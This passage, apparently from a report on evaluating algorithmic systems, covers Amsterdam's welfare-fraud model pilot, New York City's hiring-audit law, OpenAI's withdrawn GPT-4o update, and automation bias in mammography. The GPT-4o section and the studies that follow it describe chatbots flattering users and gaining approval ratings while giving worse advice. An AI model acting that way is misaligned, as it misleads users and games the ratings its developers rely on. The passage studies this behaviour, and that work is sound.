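Part of the answer may be that the live applicants differed from the test cases. Suppose a model wrongly flags 15% of the applications from each of two groups in a test. In group A, 60% of applications are worth investigating, and the model flags 37.5% of the rest (its false positive rate). In group B, 40% are worth investigating, and the false positive rate is 25%. If only 10% of each group's applications are worth investigating in live use, the same model with the same false positive rates will wrongly flag 0.9 × 37.5% ≈ 34% of group A's applications and 0.9 × 25% = 22.5%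 of group B's.

In Amsterdam, this shift alone would have pushed the gap back towards non-Dutch applicants, who had the higher base rate in the table, so it cannot explain the reversal. But the applicants may also have changed in other ways. The model never used nationality directly, and reweighting only offset the links in the old cases between nationality and inputs such as past addresses. If those links were weaker among people who applied in 2023, the correction would have been too strong.

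The labels are another possible cause. In the pilot, a flag counted as wrong if an enforcement employee decided that the application did not need investigating. If these employees found problems more readily in the files of non-Dutch applicants, more of the flags on Dutch applicants would count as wrong, whether caseworkers or the model had raised them. That could explain why both appeared to err against the same groups, but nobody has tested it.

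Chance may also have played a large part. The smallest whole numbers that fit the percentages for the original model are 61 people wrongly flagged out of 345 non-Dutch applicants and 120 out of 876 Dutch applicants. The gap between their false positive shares is 4.0 percentage points. Its standard error, which describes how much the gap would typically vary between batches of similar applicants, is

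√(0.177 × 0.823 ÷ 345 + 0.137 × 0.863 ÷ 876) = 0.024, or 2.4 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, here from −0.6 to 8.6 points. On these numbers, the gap that first alarmed the city could have been twice as large as measured, or absent. With twice as many applicants in each group, the interval would run from 0.7 to 7.3 points. The interval for the 18-point gap in false positive rates excludes zero even with the smaller groups, running from about 9 to 27 points.

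The pilot's result for women may be just as uncertain. Suppose it covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. The rate for women would be about 22% higher, but the interval for the gap would run from −0.8 to 5.3 percentage points. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought in about 6,400 applications. With the same error rates, the interval would then run from 0.7 to 3.8 points, which would rule out chance as the whole explanation.

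### A responsible process or a wrong aim

De Koning admitted that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

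Defenders of the process can point out that the city set its criteria beforehand, measured its own staff, opened the model to journalists and stopped within months. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that discrimination can only really be established once it has occurred. If she is right, some failures will only appear in a pilot, and a small pilot limits the harm. But the city's openness had gaps. Its Algorithm Register entry lists the model as out of use, but a version last changed in September 2025 still contained the claims that the model was fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing cases.

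The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, objected long before the pilot began. City staff first showed it the plan in autumn 2021. Its comments led the developers to use fewer inputs and drop age, but in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate. *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, published on the city's openresearch.amsterdam, credits the council with "valuable input" but omits its call to stop the experiment.

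Better test results would not have answered this objection, because the council opposed the aim as well as the error rates. The objection does not clearly favour the old process, in which caseworkers also look for irregularities in every application. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with living costs, paperwork and its distrust of claimants instead.

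When the city stopped the pilot, applicants went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, finds this part of the decision difficult. Weeks earlier, the city executive had argued in a letter to its audit office, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm. By mid-2025 the city had postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process several times. Gore-Langton's *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (2026) reports a similar problem at the national benefits agency UWV, where an internal analysis found that the fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly.

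Opponents of risk profiling do not accept that caseworkers' bias justifies using a model. Amnesty International wants a ban on governments' use of such algorithms and has asked agencies to stop using them in the meantime (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, warned the city before the pilot that a model balanced by nationality could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Checking ever smaller groups would also leave too few people in each for a reliable comparison. De Zwart would rather the city built an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

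## New York City's hiring-audit law and the ratio it requires

New York City law sets the fairness measure for employers that use software to screen job applicants, whereas Amsterdam chose its own measure and tested its model voluntarily. An outside auditor must calculate how often the software selects people of different sexes and races, and the employer must publish the results. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

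### Which tools the law covers and what employers must do

The city council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to tools that use AI or statistical modelling to give candidates for a job or promotion a score, classification or recommendation. It covers a tool only if the tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement. Under the city's final rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

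Whether the law applies therefore depends on the employer as well as the software. Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring CVs. One weights the score at 40%, an interview at 35% and experience at 25%, so it needs an audit. The other weights them at 33%, 34% and 33%, so it does not.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must then post a summary on its website with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that the tool will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. Candidates can ask for a different selection process,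 but the employer does not have to offer one. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

### How auditors calculate the ratio

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance. Then

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

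If a tool advances 60 of 200 women and 45 of 100 men, the rates are 30% and 45%, and the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 45 = 0.67. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women.

Under the four-fifths rule, a convention in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate whether a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. The tool in the example would fall below that threshold. Wright and colleagues stress that this is a rule of thumb, so a ratio on either side of 0.8 does not settle whether an employer has discriminated. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. It does not require any action based on the audit's results, although other discrimination laws still apply, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which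 enforces the law.

Small groups make the ratio unstable, as in Amsterdam's pilot. In a sample table in the city's rules, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must explain why and still report the group's size and selection rate.

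Many tools only score applicants and leave the employer to decide who advances. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) object that employers set their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 48 of the women and 52 of the men score above the median. The ratio of the women's scoring rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 5 of them are women, the ratio of selection rates is 0.33.

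### What interviewers can change

Recruiters usually make the final choice. They can widen the gap the tool leaves, as the official in Dana's city did, or close it. Suppose two employers each use the tool from the first example, receive the same applications and hire 30 people after interviews.

| | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 200 | 100 | |
| Advanced by the tool | 60 (30%) | 45 (45%) | 0.67 |
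| Hired by employer A | 12 (6%) | 18 (18%) | 0.33 |
| Hired by employer B | 20 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 1.00 |

The ratio for the whole process is the tool's ratio multiplied by the interviewers' ratio. Employer A's interviewers hire 20% of the women they meet and 40% of the men, for an overall ratio of 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.33. Employer B's interviewers hire 33% of the women and 22% of the men, for an overall ratio of 0.67 × 1.5 = 1.00. Both employers would publish 0.67, because the required audit covers only the tool. The audit also doesn't measure how recruiters used the scores, such as whether they overlooked low scores more readily for some candidates than for others.

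### Who applied and who was qualified

The calculation starts with the people who applied. If an advertisement reaches mostly men, and 1,000 men and 50 women apply, a tool that advances 20% of each group has a ratio of 1.00 and sends 200 men and 10 women to interview. DCWP's guidance exempts software that searches CV databases or invites people to apply, so the law does not cover this earlier stage. The law also requires ratios only for sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 50, or every applicant with a disability, could still have a ratio of 1.00 in every required category.

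The ratio also doesn't account for whether the selected candidates could do the job. A commenter in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the audit equates bias with differences in scores between groups. If the job in the example required a licence that 30% of the women and 45% of the men held, a tool that advanced every licence holder and no one else would have a ratio of 0.67, while a tool that picked people at random would have a ratio close to 1. To separate bias from differences in qualifications, the auditor would need to know who would have done the job well, and employers only learn this about the people they hire.

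Another approach is to give a tool pairs of invented candidates who differ only in name. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, does this with names that suggest a candidate's race and sex. If the decision changes, the name alone must have caused it, which an impact ratio cannot show. But *AgentFairBench* describes its test as a screen to run before deployment, because only an employer's own records can show how its real applicants fare.

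### Whose data the audit uses

An employer's published ratio may be based mostly on other employers' applicants. Vendors can pool records from all their customers, and an employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The other customers may have been hiring for different kinds of jobs. If the employer in the example contributed records for its 300 applicants to a pool of 30,000, its ratio of 0.67 would barely affect the published figure.

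When real records are too few, auditors may use test data, for which DCWP has set no requirements. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used applicant scores from a random number generator. Random scores tend to give every group about the same scoring rate, so they can't be used to assess the tool.

Many applicants also do not state their race or sex. Of the 116 published audits that Gerchick and colleagues analysed, 83% lacked this information for some applicants. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the most extreme results possible for each group. If x applicants are unknown, a group's selection rate must lie between

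selected ÷ (applied + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x).

If another 100 people in the example did not state their sex and all of them were women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 60 ÷ 300 = 20% to 160 ÷ 300 = 53%. The men's rate would still be 45%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.44 to 1.19. By the same reasoning, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed, more realistically, that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. DCWP forbids auditors to infer race or sex, which rules out estimating missing race data from surnames and addresses, a method the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* suggests for health care.

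### How many employers comply

Wright and colleagues tested the law from a job seeker's point of view. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, mainly ones that hire Cornell graduates, for audit reports and notices to candidates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

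These counts do not give a rate of violation, because an employer without a published audit might not use a covered tool, might have decided that the law does not apply to it, or might be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", since an outsider cannot tell which explanation is true. They emailed the employers to check, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

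Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. That may be because employers publish mainly favourable audits. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall short of the four-fifths rule and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Their accounts are consistent with selective publication but do not prove it.

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits, which were published up to early November 2024. The two results are closer than they look because a full audit has 23 ratios: 2 for sex, 7 for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. If each ratio had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one low ratio. Ratios within an audit are related, so this is only a rough guide.

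The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

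All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post by Timko and Schmidt from a consultancy that sells such audits. The comparison therefore shows how well DCWP checked published audits, but not how many employers failed to publish a required audit. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why it receives so few complaints or to look for violations without waiting for complaints.

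### Changes in 2026

DCWP may now enforce the law more strictly. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the agency has a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and has made algorithmic decisions one of its priorities. WilmerHale advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. In August, the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) still presented the Comptroller's audit as the main development under the city's law. They contrast the city's law with an Illinois law, in force since January, that prohibits the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions.

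The practices on which the city based its audit are losing federal support. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces workplace discrimination law, sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are probably the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. On 8 December the commission also voted to stop requiring companies to report their workforce demographics, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). Local Law 144 takes its sex and race categories from that demographic report, so the city may have to define its own.

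### Is one simple number worth requiring?

The ratio is easy to calculate because an auditor needs only counts of who applied and who advanced, whereas the health-care researchers needed laboratory results and Amsterdam's staff had to re-examine applications. Publication has also given outsiders figures on commercial tools that they could not otherwise have obtained. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

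Auditors apply the standard formula differently, which makes tools harder to compare. In 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues analysed, at least one ratio was above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate.

More seriously, employers have a reason to keep bad results private, because anyone suing for discrimination could use a low published ratio as evidence. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year and note that a lawsuit can cost much more. An employer can also avoid the requirement by giving the tool slightly less weight in hiring decisions.

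When employers and vendors do publish audit figures, people may read too much into them. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Job seekers who find a low ratio may have no figure for human reviewers to compare it with, because employers do not have to publish one. Human decisions can also differ between groups, as those of Amsterdam's caseworkers did, so a candidate who avoids the software will not necessarily get a fairer decision.

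Most of these objections concern the law's scope and enforcement, and amendments could address them. Wright and colleagues propose covering every tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight employers say they give it, and requiring employers to report on the alternative to the tool too. Gerchick and colleagues want a central public register of audits, and results at the cut-offs that employers actually use. They also suggest auditing tools as part of the full hiring process, which would show the difference between employers A and B. Employers would need to record applicants' race and sex at every stage to do this, and most published audits already lack this information for some of the people the tool assessed.

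## The withdrawn GPT-4o update and user approval as a measure

New York's hiring audits test the software without the recruiters who use it. OpenAI went further in April 2025 and tested an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, on real users, who liked it. The company withdrew the update days after its full release because the chatbot had started to flatter people and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account published the same week. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

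### How the update passed its tests

The update changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI trains models like GPT-4o partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

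The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which resemble benchmarks and cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one on thumbs ratings, choices between paired replies and patterns of use, and those results looked good too. But some of the expert staff who chatted with the model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several were worried about its tone and style, though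 none explicitly reported sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

OpenAI chose to release the update because of the favourable numbers, despite the testers' unease. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained that the model had become obsequious, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI. By Sunday the company agreed that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

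Neither account gives figures from the tests, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the new version or how much of the change in behaviour came from the thumbs data.

### Why ratings can rise as advice gets worse

A thumbs-up is a proxy label, like the cost of care in the hospital algorithm. It records that a user was pleased at that moment, and developers treat it as a sign of a good reply. They are often right, because someone whose spreadsheet formula fails will probably click thumbs-down. But people who ask for personal advice usually can't check the answer, and many would like to hear that they did nothing wrong. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting such quirks in their raters instead of giving better replies.

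Suppose a man asks whether he was right to read out his brother's private message at a family dinner. The model could tell him he was wrong, or praise his honesty. The scores below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 10. The last two columns show the total reward under two weightings.

| Reply | Main signal | User approval | 80% main, 20% approval | 30% main, 70% approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
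| Candid | 8 | 6 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| Flattering | 5 | 8 | 5.6 | 7.1 |

With these scores, training favours flattery once approval makes up more than 60% of the reward, even though the replies and people's opinions of them stay the same.

The A/B test can then make the result look like progress. Suppose four-fifths of conversations are practical tasks, where 90% of ratings are thumbs-up for both versions. The rest are requests for advice, where the old version gets 60% and the flattering one 80%. The overall figure rises from 84% to 88%, and the whole gain comes from worse advice. Assigning users at random would correctly show that the update caused the higher ratings, but not whether it was better for people, which is what the company wanted to know.

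### Experiments with flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often models flatter people and how the flattery affects those people. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

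The Decoder quotes another example from the study, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer explained that visitors to such parks are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". The researchers used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the model was already sycophantic before the April update.

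They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots for eight rounds. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they built both chatbots from GPT-4o. They told one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to do the opposite.

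The table gives the estimated effect of flattery, in points. Participants rated trust from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they were | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
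| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning to it | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A developer who saw only the last four rows would release the flattering model without seeing its effect on people's judgement, which is in the first two rows. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 50% of those who had read flattering replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

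In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Those told it came from an AI trusted the source less and rated the reply lower, but flattery influenced them just as much. A questionnaire about trust would not have measured this influence, because people can distrust an adviser and still be influenced by its opinion.

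The experiments had no neutral reply because people tended to read attempts at neutrality as approval. The figures compare flattery with disapproval, so some of the gap in ratings may reflect annoyance at being criticized. In the imagined disputes, flattery moved people away from an independent standard, the forum's verdict. The real conflicts had no such standard. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, and a participant who had behaved well would have been right to ignore the disapproving chatbot. That experiment shows that flattery changes people's minds and earns higher ratings, but it can't show which group judged their conflicts better. The researchers also didn't follow participants to see who apologized.

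### How users rated real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude in *Who's in Charge?* to see whether the same thing happens outside experiments. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for conversations that could disempower users, who might come away with false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the AI, or let it make personal decisions and write personal messages for them. One Claude model filtered out conversations unrelated to these risks, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a separate set of conversations that people had also rated, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human ratings.

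Severe cases were rare among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

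The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up ratings was above average in conversations with a moderate or severe risk, for all three kinds of risk. It was also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it. It was well below average when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that users had made judgements or acted in ways that went against their own values. Some users, for example, had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and then written "it wasn't me".

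A rating can reflect harm only if the user has noticed it by the time they rate the response. If a chatbot has wrongly persuaded someone that their colleagues are spying on them, that person may feel helped and give it a high rating.

These data can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, but the experiments by Cheng and colleagues make that comparison. The sample of rated conversations also changes over time. Risky conversations became more common in it during 2025, especially from around June, but Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. Possibly, models made fewer plain mistakes, so fewer people clicked to complain about them and other kinds of conversation took up a larger share of the sample.

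Developers often use ratings to train a preference model that predicts which replies people will favour, then use its scores as a reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude. They had Claude write up to 32 replies to each prompt and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more replies did not much change how often the selected reply was disempowering. This preference model therefore did not favour disempowering replies as the raw ratings had, but it did little to reduce them either.

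### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

In early 2025, the research group METR tested how well software developers judge an AI tool they use for their own work. The study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), included 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

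The table converts the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the developers | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The measured slowdown was 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After many hours with the tools, the developers still thought the tools had made them faster.

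The developers recorded how long they spent on each task, so the measured times were self-reports too. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, but misjudged the difference AI made, which METR could estimate because of the coin flip.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. Some said the work took less effort, and many kept using Cursor after the study. They may have had good reason to like the tool, but it slowed them down, so their approval was poor evidence about speed.

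Coding benchmarks were also misleading in this setting, because models that scored well on them did not save these developers time. Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing from developers who knew very large, old projects intimately. The result is now dated, since developers have moved on to far more capable models.

### Why the follow-up was harder to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change, and METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

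The main reason is that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. More of them refused to join a study that would forbid AI for half their tasks, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also contributed. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

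Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 4 of 20 hours, or 20%. If she holds back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the coin flip is still fair but applies only to the seven tasks she submits, and the trial measures a saving of 1 hour in 14, or 7%.

Time had also become harder to measure. Developers often did something else while an AI agent worked on a task, and could not easily say how long the task had taken. Some also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, though its data are only weak evidence of how much.

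METR also returned to surveys, publishing one of 349 technical workers in May (METR, 2026). The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. When respondents were asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, but the project may hardly need it. Epoch AI, another research group, gives a similar reason for treating its own estimates of time saved as upper limits.

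Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

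### What ratings are good for, and what OpenAI changed

Approval and trust surveys are good at measuring whether people want to use something. Software developers who turn down paid work because they would have to give up AI for half their tasks show how much they want it, whatever it does to their speed. This matters to AI developers because a tool can't help people who refuse to use it. Patients' satisfaction with a clinic is similarly useful, but it is limited as evidence about their health. To find out whether people follow advice only when it is right, evaluators have to observe their decisions, as researchers have done with radiologists.

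Ratings also reveal faults that users can see. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down a useful sign that something went wrong, and users' feedback after the release helped expose the problem within days. Surveys are also cheap, and they can collect observations that no one thought to count, such as a tester's remark that a model feels off.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction should help when users come to regret a conversation, but less when they continue to believe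 something false.

If testers' doubts can block a release, a few specialists may stop a change that would serve millions of people well. OpenAI also decided to add sycophancy tests, which depend less on any one tester's taste, to its release process. Such a test can be as simple as giving the model the forum posts that Cheng and colleagues used and counting how often it sides with someone whom most readers thought was wrong. This model-level score could have revealed a fault that had counted in the update's favour in OpenAI's trial with real users.

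## AI in breast-cancer screening: radiologists' reliance and patients' outcomes

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) measured radiologists' reliance on AI by giving them suggestions that were sometimes deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. Yet in a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists working with a real AI system detected more cancers than those working without it, with no evidence that they missed more.

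### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

In the experiment, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and gave each a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They also saw the category supposedly chosen by an AI system, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system look reliable. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

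| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a test with only correct suggestions would have shown little benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale, which in a clinic could lead to needless tests for healthy women.

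The radiologists sometimes rejected good advice too. If the middle column describes the 28 test mammograms with correct suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists were right on (28 × 0.797 + 12 × 0.198) ÷ 40 = 62% of the 40 mammograms. The suggestions were right on 28 of the 40, or 70%, so these radiologists would have scored higher by copying every suggestion. The very experienced group scored about 71%.

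The experiment can't show how many mistakes the wrong suggestions caused, because the radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram. Some of the 12 images may have been so difficult that many radiologists would have misread them without a suggestion.

Two other studies had people read the same images with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans both ways. On the scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated them unremarkable 63% of the time without AI and 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

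The other study used a commercial mammography system and tracked readers' eye movements, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). Ten readers examined 60 cases without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. On 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, dropped from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also fixed their eyes on these images slightly less often and for less time.

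The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had marked needlessly, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. This may be because the system gave each mark a score, and low scores reassured readers. On one healthy mammogram with marks scored 35%, 35% and 10%, six readers wrongly marked an area for recall without AI, and two did with it. Averaging over all the AI's mistakes would have hidden that readers did better with AI when it raised false alarms and worse when it missed cancers.

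### Trust questionnaires and weight of advice

Dratsch and colleagues also asked the radiologists how accurate they thought the AI was and how confident they were in their own ratings. Other researchers measure trust with a standard questionnaire, such as the well-known one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system, for example that it is reliable or that it is deceptive, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Researchers usually reverse the scores for the five distrustful statements and then average all 12. Like a thumbs-up for a chatbot, this average can't show which suggestions someone followed.

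Weight of advice measures how far a suggestion moves someone's estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate).

If a radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 20%, the AI puts it at 60% and she settles on 50%, the weight she gave the AI's advice is (50 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The weight is undefined if she and the AI agreed from the start, because the formula would divide by zero.

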